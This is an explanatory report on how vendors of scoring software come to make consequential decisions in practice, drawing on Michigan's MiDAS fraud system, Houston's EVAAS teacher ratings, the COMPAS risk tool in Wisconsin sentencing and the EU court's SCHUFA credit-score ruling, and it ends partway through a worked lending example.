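# Vendor capture of consequential automated decisions and how to prevent it

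## How a vendor comes to make the decision

Government agencies, banks, employers and insurers buy software that scores, ranks or judges people. An unemployment office may buy a system that flags fraud, and a state's courts may buy one that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Officially, the office or the judge still decides. Vendor capture occurs when the company that sold the system makes the final decision in practice. This can happen even with simple technology. One of the best-documented American failures in this area involved a program that followed fixed rules, without machine learning.

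### Michigan's fraud system

In 2010, after the recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired contractors to create the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped write the request for proposals and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, adapted its own off-the-shelf product to the agency's needs. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a survey for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, puts the price of FAST's work at $47 million.

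The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit against the two companies. When a claimant's records did not match what an employer had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS found deliberate fraud. It made the same finding if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The system then issued the notices, demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid sum, and began intercepting tax refunds. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, never answered a questionnaire posted to her online account. The agency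 billed her $34,475, of which $7,095 was the alleged overpayment.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). A wider review covered more than 62,000 people who had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 70% of those cases and led to $20.8 million in refunds (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The usual estimate is that the agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Some lost their homes, and others went bankrupt.

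The state paid most of the bill. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for roughly 3,000 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that many of the accused did not qualify, because the class covered only people whom the agency had made to pay, or whose tax refunds it had taken, without a chance to be heard. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that two agency supervisors were not liable to the last claimants in the federal suit because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The contractors settled with four claimants for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial.

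### Authority to decide and power to decide

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's liberty, income, job, credit, housing, health care or safety. A finding of benefit fraud is one example. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, score or automated service. The buyer is the agency or company that uses the vendor's system on people and is legally responsible for the decision. The final arbiter is the party whose output determines the outcome in practice, even if the contract or the law gives that authority to someone else.

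A Michigan statute required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. In practice, MiDAS usually made its findings at night, with nobody present. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against her. But the system's log marked each change of status "batch", meaning the step was automatic, and the changes came seconds apart, between eight in the evening and one in the morning.

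That settles whether a person decided Mendyk's case, but the record is mixed on whether a *vendor* did. The decision rules, which the court calls logic trees, came from the agency, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. FAST wrote the code. CSG did more than its title of project manager suggests. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling by the same district court, found that the state had relied on CSG's expertise for a request for proposals that called for software able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. But CSG advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations and to make the questionnaire clearer about what was at stake, and the agency did neither.

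Fergusson attributes the false accusations to errors in the system's design. That explanation is fair but incomplete, and the court record does not support blaming FAST for the design. The agency wrote the software's rules itself, within a plan that an outside adviser had done much to shape, and then let the software decide individual cases. The agency gave up its judgment with the vendor's help, but in a full case of vendor capture the vendor would also have written the rules.

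### Five routes

A vendor gains practical power over a decision when its system's output binds the buyer, when the buyer cannot inspect that output, when reviewers follow it, when settings such as thresholds contain policy choices the buyer never made, or when the buyer cannot leave the vendor. Several of these conditions usually occur together, but they need different remedies, so this section discusses them separately.

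A system's output binds the buyer if it takes effect without further action by the buyer's staff. The consulting firm Deloitte sells states an unemployment system called uFACTS, which checks applicants' details against Deloitte's own database and evaluates their eligibility with proprietary code. Fergusson writes that in some cases an application may fail without any human review. In those cases, the state still has full legal power over the applicant but does not use it.

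Agencies often cannot inspect the algorithms they use. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and a substantial account of its development. In most instances, the agencies' documents showed that they had no access to the algorithm. An agency without access can accept or ignore a score, but it cannot find a mistake in it.

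A reviewer with formal power to disagree may still have good reasons to go along. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development received SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini model and recommends which regulations to cut. *FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem 2026) reports that staff had to justify any disagreement with it in writing. The recommendations concerned rules, not individual people, but the same requirement could easily be applied to decisions about people. CSG had proposed something similar for Michigan, where an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to depart from the system's recommendation. Under either arrangement, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, which gives a tired or busy reviewer a reason to agree.

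Setting the threshold is the least visible way for a vendor to end up making the decision. A fraud model typically gives each claim a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the agency acts. Take an invented case of 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With a low threshold, the system flags 900 of the frauds and 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950 people. About 85% of those flagged are then innocent. With a higher threshold, it flags 600 of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest claims, or 495 people, and the innocent share falls to about 45%. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 300 more frauds but adds 4,455 false accusations, roughly 15 for each extra fraud caught. Whether to accept that trade-off is a question about how a state should treat its citizens, which engineering skill can't settle. But if the software arrives with a default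 threshold and nobody at the agency changes it, the engineer who set it has made that choice.

Another cause is lock-in, a buyer's inability to leave a vendor at bearable cost. Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later agreed to pay Deloitte $78 million for a replacement system, which officials in 2024 expected to have fully working in 2025. Lock-in may not explain all of that ten-year delay, since public agencies are slow for many reasons, but the case illustrates how long a buyer can stay with a system it knows to be inadequate. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, argue that federal buying practice magnifies the potential for "vendor capture at scale". They attribute this partly to a legal preference, dating from 1979, for buying from the private sector. An agency that seldom builds its own systems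 will have few people who could take one over. Contract terms on data and formats also affect how easily a buyer can leave.

### One buyer's vendor, many buyers' model

Concentration can mean that a single vendor holds power over a single buyer's decisions, as when a county cannot check or replace the company that scores its child-abuse reports. It can also mean that many buyers use one model, so the same mistake can reach the same people wherever they apply. This report calls that danger shared-model risk, and the usual example is hiring tools that many employers share. The two kinds of concentration are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. A vendor may completely capture one county's decisions with a system that affects nobody elsewhere, while buyers across the country may all use one model and still be free to overrule it.

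Fergusson's survey suggests that American states face both. It identified more than 600 state contracts for AI systems through public contracting databases and records requests. This figure doesn't measure how often vendors decide, because EPIC counts any system that automates a process or aids a human decision, including those that simply follow rules, like MiDAS. Public databases also contain only what states choose to publish. The survey still indicates how widely some products are sold. Nine states, including California, New York and Ohio, appear as users of uFACTS, and a Thomson Reuters fraud detection product is available to 42.

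The way states buy helps explain this. In ordinary competitive bidding, companies answer a public request and the agency picks among them. Emergency exemptions allow agencies to skip that step, and during the pandemic Deloitte earned more than $410 million from uFACTS contracts with at least eight states that held no competition. Under cooperative purchasing, one lead state negotiates a master agreement and other states buy from it, so a single negotiation can place the same product in dozens of agencies. The nine uFACTS customers do not necessarily use identical decision logic, however, because unemployment rules differ from state to state. The number of contracts does not show how much of that logic they share.

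### Buying as policymaking

Mulligan and Bamberger, of Berkeley, give the best-known account of why public agencies let this happen. They start by observing that designing a machine-learning system (one that finds its own patterns in data) means making policy. Someone must decide what the system should optimise, what it should predict, which data to train it on, how its output will reach the official who uses it, and how to trade false positives against false negatives.

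Under administrative law, a U.S. agency making policy is generally expected to deliberate, build a factual record, give reasons and let the public take part, but these procedures largely don't apply when it buys things. Procurement law protects values such as price, fair bidding and competition, and for the most part only a losing bidder can challenge a contract in court. So if a purchased product contains a policy, the agency can adopt that policy without anyone having to defend it, and quite possibly without anyone at the agency knowing it is there.

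Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending and that Wisconsin judges used at sentencing. A defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged its use and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review his case. The federal government opposed review in 2017. It conceded that using gender in such assessments raised a serious constitutional question, but argued that this was the wrong case in which to decide it because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Wisconsin said that the tool compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about how to account for gender, and conclude that it had left the choice to the vendor.

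They want agencies to treat adopting such systems as policymaking, with technical experts inside government, impact assessments and public input. They also ask for "contestable design", which means software that exposes its value-laden settings and prompts people to question them.

I think Michigan both supports this argument and shows where it needs an addition.

The agency there had written the rules itself, but it still had not deliberated over them. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody took his advice. A manager who worked on the forms could not recall any discussion of whether they gave claimants due process.

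### The duty to give reasons

Two more recent arguments tie the problem to a legal duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how U.S. federal agencies act, a court can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice, and it may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider.

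Goodwin and Salem apply this to the writing of regulations. If a model has relied on an improper factor, so has the agency that used it, and the agency has no way of knowing. They argue that the agency needs, at a minimum, information on how the vendor trained the model. But federal agencies mostly buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial goods and treats the government like any other customer. The agency can ask for more than other customers get, but the vendor can refuse. Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency generally cannot meet its duty to give reasons if it buys a model this way. They would have agencies make such purchases under Part 15, a slower procedure in which the agency negotiates its own terms.

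Part 12's diagnosis is convincing, but its remedy may achieve less than intended, because a description of the training data does not show which factors drove a particular recommendation. Part 12 calls the remedy a starting point.

Tillipman, in *Abdicated Judgment*, considers a narrower case, the award of government contracts, where the responsible official must exercise independent judgment and document the reasons. She imagines an understaffed official who receives a fifty-page evaluation from an AI tool, sees no obvious errors and adopts it. A losing bidder sues. The file contains many ratings and tables, but nobody in the government can explain why the winner won. Tillipman acknowledges that officials have always relied on the work of others and that courts allow it. But an official can question a human evaluator and send the work back, whereas a vendor's licence may bar the official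 from examining how the tool reached its ratings.

Her scenario is hypothetical, and she cites no ruling that overturns an award on this ground. She also doesn't think the law has to change much. Agencies should use their contracts to get enough information to understand how a tool applies their criteria, and the practical ability to question and override its output.

### Can a contract do the work?

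Coglianese and Lampmann took a position close to that last recommendation in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), arguing that the purchase is the best place to begin. Mulligan and Bamberger see procurement as the way policy escapes scrutiny, but Coglianese and Lampmann consider it an underused tool and worry that hasty legislation would prevent much of what AI could do for public services. They see three advantages in contracts over statutes. An agency can act without waiting for a legislature. It can fit the terms to the particular use and revise them as it learns. And because governments are such large customers, vendors that change their practices for one may find it easier to change them for everybody. The terms they propose cover access to information despite trade secrets, data privacy, impact statements, audits and public participation.

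The obvious objection is that agencies lack leverage. Tillipman observes that they rarely press for transparency, and that the largest civilian buying agency has signed government-wide deals with leading AI firms on standard commercial terms. But the two sides disagree partly because they write about different products. Coglianese and Lampmann write mainly about custom systems, where the agency is paying for something new and can specify what it wants. Goodwin and Salem write about commercial models that a vendor sells to any customer. One could consistently believe that contracts can do a great deal for custom systems and rather little for commercial models.

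Even a good contract clause needs someone to enforce it. FAST's contract required it to ensure that the templates for MiDAS notices complied with federal and state "delivery requirements". The district court later cited that promise among its reasons for refusing to dismiss FAST from the case, but the promise had not helped the people who received the notices in 2014.

Three kinds of rules are meant to keep the decision with the buyer. Procurement rules set out what a buyer must ask for and what rights it must obtain before signing a contract. Audit rules require someone other than the system's builder to examine it against a stated standard. Attribution rules establish which model, setting, company and person produced a given decision and who answers for it. Where attribution rules are weak, the vendor has little reason to take care. *The HR Software Loophole* (2026) argues this about companies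 whose hiring and payroll software contributes to breaches of employment law but who rarely bear any liability.

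## Houston's teacher scores and the formula the school district could not check

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which the software company SAS calculates from pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS supplied the formula and the district had no way to check the results, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency wrote the rules that its software applied. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The 2017 ruling in their case was the first in its federal circuit on using a private company's algorithm to dismiss public school teachers.

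### From test results to a rating

Value-added estimation is meant to separate what a teacher contributed from what the pupils already knew. Pupils who arrive two years behind may learn a great deal and still finish below average, so a rating based on the class average would penalize their teacher. A value-added model instead predicts each pupil's score from earlier tests, compares the prediction with the actual score, and attributes the typical gap to the teacher.

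SAS describes two main versions in a white paper. The simpler one comes down to this:

actual score = a + b × predicted score + teacher effect + remainder

The predicted score is a weighted combination of at least three of the pupil's past results. The software estimates a and b from the pupils who took the test. The remainder is anything that past results and the teacher don't explain, such as a bad night's sleep. SAS does not normally adjust for poverty or family background, arguing that a pupil's earlier scores already reflect them.

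An invented class of five pupils has predicted scores of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, with a set to 0 and b set to 1. The pupils actually score 38, 41, 49, 50 and 57, which is 3 points below prediction on average. The model attributes only part of this gap to the teacher. It starts from the assumption that every teacher is average until the data suggest otherwise, and it moves the estimate much closer to zero when a class is small. If it keeps two-thirds of the gap, the teacher effect is −2.

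The Teacher Gain Index is that effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. In Houston, an index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average growth. The district rated teachers "below" if their index was from −2 up to −1, and "well below" if it was under −2. The invented teacher gets −1.98 and rates "below" if the standard error is 1.01, but gets −2.02 and rates "well below" if it is 0.99.

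### From a rating to a dismissal

Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% in 2014–15. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounted in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) how the district also tied teachers' jobs directly to the score. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract. It set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and defined "ineffective" by an EVAAS cutoff of −2.00. The school board tracked progress towards the goal, and the district also judged principals on it.

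The district said it dismissed nobody on the score alone. The court thought the evidence suggested otherwise. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or took other posts before any termination hearing. The district wrote to four teachers giving lack of student progress or low value-added growth as the reason.

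Even so, the score did not decide most cases. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers rated ineffective left, against a goal of 85%, and some of them might have left anyway. SAS's output probably decided the outcome for a few teachers, but for the rest it was heavy pressure that somebody in the district could still resist.

Supervisors also rated teachers' classroom practice, which should have provided an independent check on their EVAAS scores. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors bring those ratings into line with the scores. The district denied it, and the court found a genuine dispute of fact. If the teachers were right, the supervisors' ratings partly reflected the vendor's scores instead of the supervisors' own judgment.

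### Why nobody in Houston could redo the sum

The court separated the question of whether EVAAS measures good teaching from the question of whether SAS had calculated a given score correctly by its own method, with the right data and working software. Nobody in Houston could answer even the second question. SAS treated its code and algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so. It conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

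The general method is public. SAS gives the equations in a white paper, and Pennsylvania's education department, another buyer, defends the method in *Methodology, Research & Statewide Data* as published since 1998 and nationally peer reviewed. But the equations alone are not enough to recompute a teacher's score. A checker would also need the code, the decision rules, and the test histories of the teacher's pupils and of the pupils across the state whose results set the standard of comparison.

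The district told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's information without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that the rerun might change everyone else's reports. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". The white paper helps explain this fragility. In SAS's model for subjects tested every year, the estimate for a fifth-grade teacher takes account of the pupils' third- and fourth-grade teachers, so an error about one of them can affect the others. A teacher would therefore need the data behind all the scores to be sure that their own was correct.

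Any system that grades people against each other has some of this interdependence. Most corrections would presumably move other teachers' scores very little. But the district reported scores to two decimal places and attached a career penalty to a cutoff, so even a small change could determine whether a teacher was penalized.

### What the Houston court decided

When the district asked to end the case without a trial, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith dismissed three of the teachers' four claims under the Fourteenth Amendment.

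Smith rejected the teachers' argument that EVAAS was irrational because its scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain classes, and inconsistent with other measures of good teaching. Under the legal test, a policy need only be a rational means to a legitimate end, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test growth. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, since teachers knew that a low score could lead to dismissal. The equal protection claim, which rested on the alleged alignment of two ratings, failed because aligning ratings does not sort people into groups.

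Only the procedural due process claim survived. Procedural due process requires the government to give people a fair hearing before it takes their liberty or property. Most of the teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, and circuit precedent required the district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law already gave teachers a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but these protections help little if the main evidence is a number whose calculation no witness can explain.

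Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They received a description of the general testing methods and could question the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough because they could not check their own results. Smith thought the teachers' position was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine, while experts still disputed whether value-added scores measure effectiveness at all.

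The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as only one factor. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score, given the exit goal and the new ground for non-renewal.

The judge accepted that the teachers could not use the Constitution to force SAS to publish its trade secrets, but those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. Where a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This places the burden on the buyer, which may not dismiss people with such a formula even though the vendor may keep it secret.

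The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who cannot "independently test or challenge the score". It also agreed to set up a panel with faculty members to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it. The promise about scores covers only termination, so the district could still use such scores for bonuses or coaching.

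### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a trial court use a secret score. Loomis had challenged his COMPAS score, which rated his risk of reoffending. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

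Northpointe, the vendor, would not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors. Loomis argued that this denied him his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because his COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including the number of his past arrests, and he could correct any wrong answers. He could also point to other evidence that the score was mistaken.

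The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry five written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
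- The scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, and did not design it for sentencing.

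The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Smith cited *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor", and Houston's written policies gave the score far more weight than that. The courts did differ on what counts as a fair chance to reply. In Wisconsin it was enough that Loomis could check his answers and argue against the result, while the Houston teachers were entitled to test the result itself.

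### Can a court enforce "not determinative"?

A higher court can easily check whether the report carried the warnings and whether the judge listed other reasons, but it has much more trouble finding out whether the score changed the outcome. In Loomis's case, the main evidence was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this.

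The judge may have been sincere and still wrong. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), points to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards it even when the number is poor evidence. A judge who sees a high score may lengthen a sentence without noticing why. The comment also objects that judges can't tell from the warnings how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" could justify either ignoring COMPAS or giving it slightly less weight.

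The hidden weights also complicate the requirement of independent reasons. Northpointe's guide explains that the risk scores rest largely on criminal history. The judge cited Loomis's history and then cited COMPAS as further support. But a score based mostly on a man's arrests will naturally match the view of a judge who has just read about them, so the match adds little, and how little depends on the weights. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes that even for secretive tools the questionnaires are often freely available, while the weights are in many cases the least transparent part. Loomis could see much of what went into his score, but neither he nor the judge could tell whether relying on it meant counting the same facts twice.

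The permitted and forbidden uses also overlap. A judge may consider COMPAS when asking whether an offender can live safely in the community, but may not use it to determine whether he goes to prison, and these questions are nearly the same for a borderline candidate for probation.

Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* goes further and asks why a court should use the score at all if it is acceptable only when the sentence would have been the same without it. If the score can change the sentence, the due process problem remains. The Wisconsin court partly answered this objection by also allowing COMPAS to inform the terms of supervision, such as drug testing or reporting requirements, where it can be useful without sending anyone to prison. The objection still seems right for the choice between prison and probation.

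Two of the justices who agreed with the result also had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to check from a transcript. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

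So the proviso works best against an institution that writes its policy down. Because Houston had a written exit goal, the score's influence could be proved from the district's own documents. A single judge weighing several factors leaves no such record, so the requirement depends largely on the judge's own account.

### The case for secrecy

Vendors have a real interest in secrecy, because a rival could copy a published model without paying to develop it, and companies might then invest less in building one. Northpointe told a federal court in New York that showing its most sensitive material to one critic would threaten its "very existence". SAS can also argue that secrecy does little harm because outsiders have examined its methods. Its *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* cites a 2007 paper by two researchers at RAND, a research institute, as having verified its models. That paper is evidence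 for the method in general, but it doesn't help a teacher whose class list contains the wrong pupils.

One reply is inspection under a protective order, in which a court lets a few named people see the material and punishes them if they leak it. In one example, the New York case *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), eight people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the state's parole board. They alleged that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them and that the board did not know how COMPAS treated age. State rules require the board to consider COMPAS scores and to give an individual reason whenever it departs from a score to deny release.

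The court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models behind two COMPAS scales and the data it had used to build them. Only eight named lawyers could see the material, and any expert needed Northpointe's consent or a court ruling. Northpointe objected to the plaintiffs' expert, the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who had said publicly that the company should be put out of business. The court gave her access, with extra restrictions. It found that she had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the order, and that the lawyers could not understand the models without her. The possible harm to Northpointe was serious but financial, and courts can usually remedy such harm with an injunction or damages.

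*Flores* also complicates the idea that COMPAS was making the decisions. Northpointe pointed out that seven of the eight plaintiffs had favourable risk scores when the board denied them parole, so high COMPAS scores were not what kept those seven in prison.

A protective order requires a lawsuit, lawyers and an expert, and the people the score affects may never see what the expert finds. The access it grants can also be too narrow, because code isn't enough without the full data and the decision rules. In Houston, the plaintiffs' side worked under an order protecting SAS's secrets (Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*), and their expert still could not reproduce the scores.

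The other reply is to let vendors keep their formulas secret but ban unverifiable scores from high-stakes decisions. The Houston settlement does this for dismissals, and the Harvard comment suggests it for sentencing. A vendor can then either open its system to checks or give up that part of the market. Critics could fairly object that the alternative to a secret score is often a principal's or a judge's hunch, which nobody can recompute either, although a principal can be questioned at a hearing. In some cases a public model could replace the secret one. Rudin argues that publicly available models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which would mean that the public gains nothing from the secrecy.

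A buyer should not act on a score it cannot verify. It makes sense to place this duty on the buyer, because one teacher could never assemble the statewide data needed to check EVAAS, even with the code. A school district or state is far better placed to check the scores or pay someone independent to do it. It can also refuse to sign a contract that rules out checking or makes correcting one record unaffordable.

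### What later courts and legislatures did

Neither ruling settled the law for the country. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court considered three cases about another sentencing tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, but did not decide the due process question because the defendants had not raised it properly at sentencing (American Judges Association, *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, 2018).

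Idaho's legislature went further than any of these courts. *Idaho Code § 19-1910* requires the material used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. No builder or user may invoke trade secrecy to block discovery of that material, and defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own scores. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind. The bill's author writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that his original version would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it. The statute covers pretrial tools, so it would not have applied to the use of COMPAS at Loomis's sentencing.

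EVAAS is still widely used. SAS now runs a statewide value-added model for Texas. According to *Texas VAM*, the Texas Education Agency uses it in 2026–27 to check the evidence that districts submit when they designate teachers under a state incentive programme. The agency has published the model's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024), which gives teachers more information than Houston's teachers had. Utah uses a SAS model for a teacher merit award.

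These schemes reward teachers, but the Houston claim depended on a property interest in a job. A federal court in Tennessee held in 2016 that teachers have no such interest in a performance bonus, so a teacher who misses an award because of a miscalculated score may have no due process claim. The Houston rule does not apply to private employers, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds only the government. European law also covers private companies, partly by requiring them to disclose how a score works.

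## SCHUFA and the ruling that a credit score can be the decision

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms. It would not say which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

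She complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA had itself made a decision about her by producing the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

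The European ruling can place duties on the vendor as well as the buyer, whereas the Houston ruling put the burden on the buyer alone. This matters a good deal in Germany, where SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*).

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody objects.

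A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

Article 15 also gives someone who has been the subject of such a decision the right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company that made the decision has to provide it. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA does not have to give the applicant this information.

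### How the court reached its answer

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU examined these conditions in turn.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the word covers calculating the probability that someone will pay their debts.

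The court readily accepted that the scoring was automated. SCHUFA places each person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. Software does this without anyone looking at the individual case. This counts as profiling under the GDPR, and no party disputed that.

The condition about effects was harder to meet, because a score in SCHUFA's database affects nobody until a lender uses it. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". On those facts, the score plays a "determining role", so producing it is already a decision that significantly affects the applicant.

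The court supported this by considering a narrower reading, in which scoring is only preparation and the bank alone decides. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to the applicant, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its decision, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". I find this the stronger half of the judgment, since it would hold even if calling a probability a decision seemed a stretch.

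The ruling has two weak points. The CJEU examined no evidence about how banks use scores, and took the words "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court. It also used "draws strongly" and "determining role" as if they meant the same thing, but a bank could draw strongly on a score and still approve many people who scored badly.

The judgment also did not settle the woman's case. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, as it explained in a press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Wiesbaden judges still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the relevant paragraph of the Federal Data Protection Act regulated only the use of a score, not its creation.

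### One score, two lenders

An invented applicant has a score of 86%, and applies for the same loan from two lenders.

The first lender has a cutoff of 90%. Out of every 100 applicants below it, the lender refuses 98, including the applicant here, and accepts two long-standing customers. This is very close to the situation that the CJEU described, so the scoring company has made a decision about her. The company needs one of the three exceptions to do this lawfully, and it must explain the score to her if she asks.

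The second lender adds up points and requires 60 out of 100. The credit score is worth up to 40 points, income up to 35 and low existing debts up to 25. The applicant's 86% score gives her 18 points. She gets 24 for income and 16 for debts, which makes 58, and the lender refuses her. Another applicant with the same 86% score gets 30 for income and 20 for debts, which makes 68, and receives the loan.

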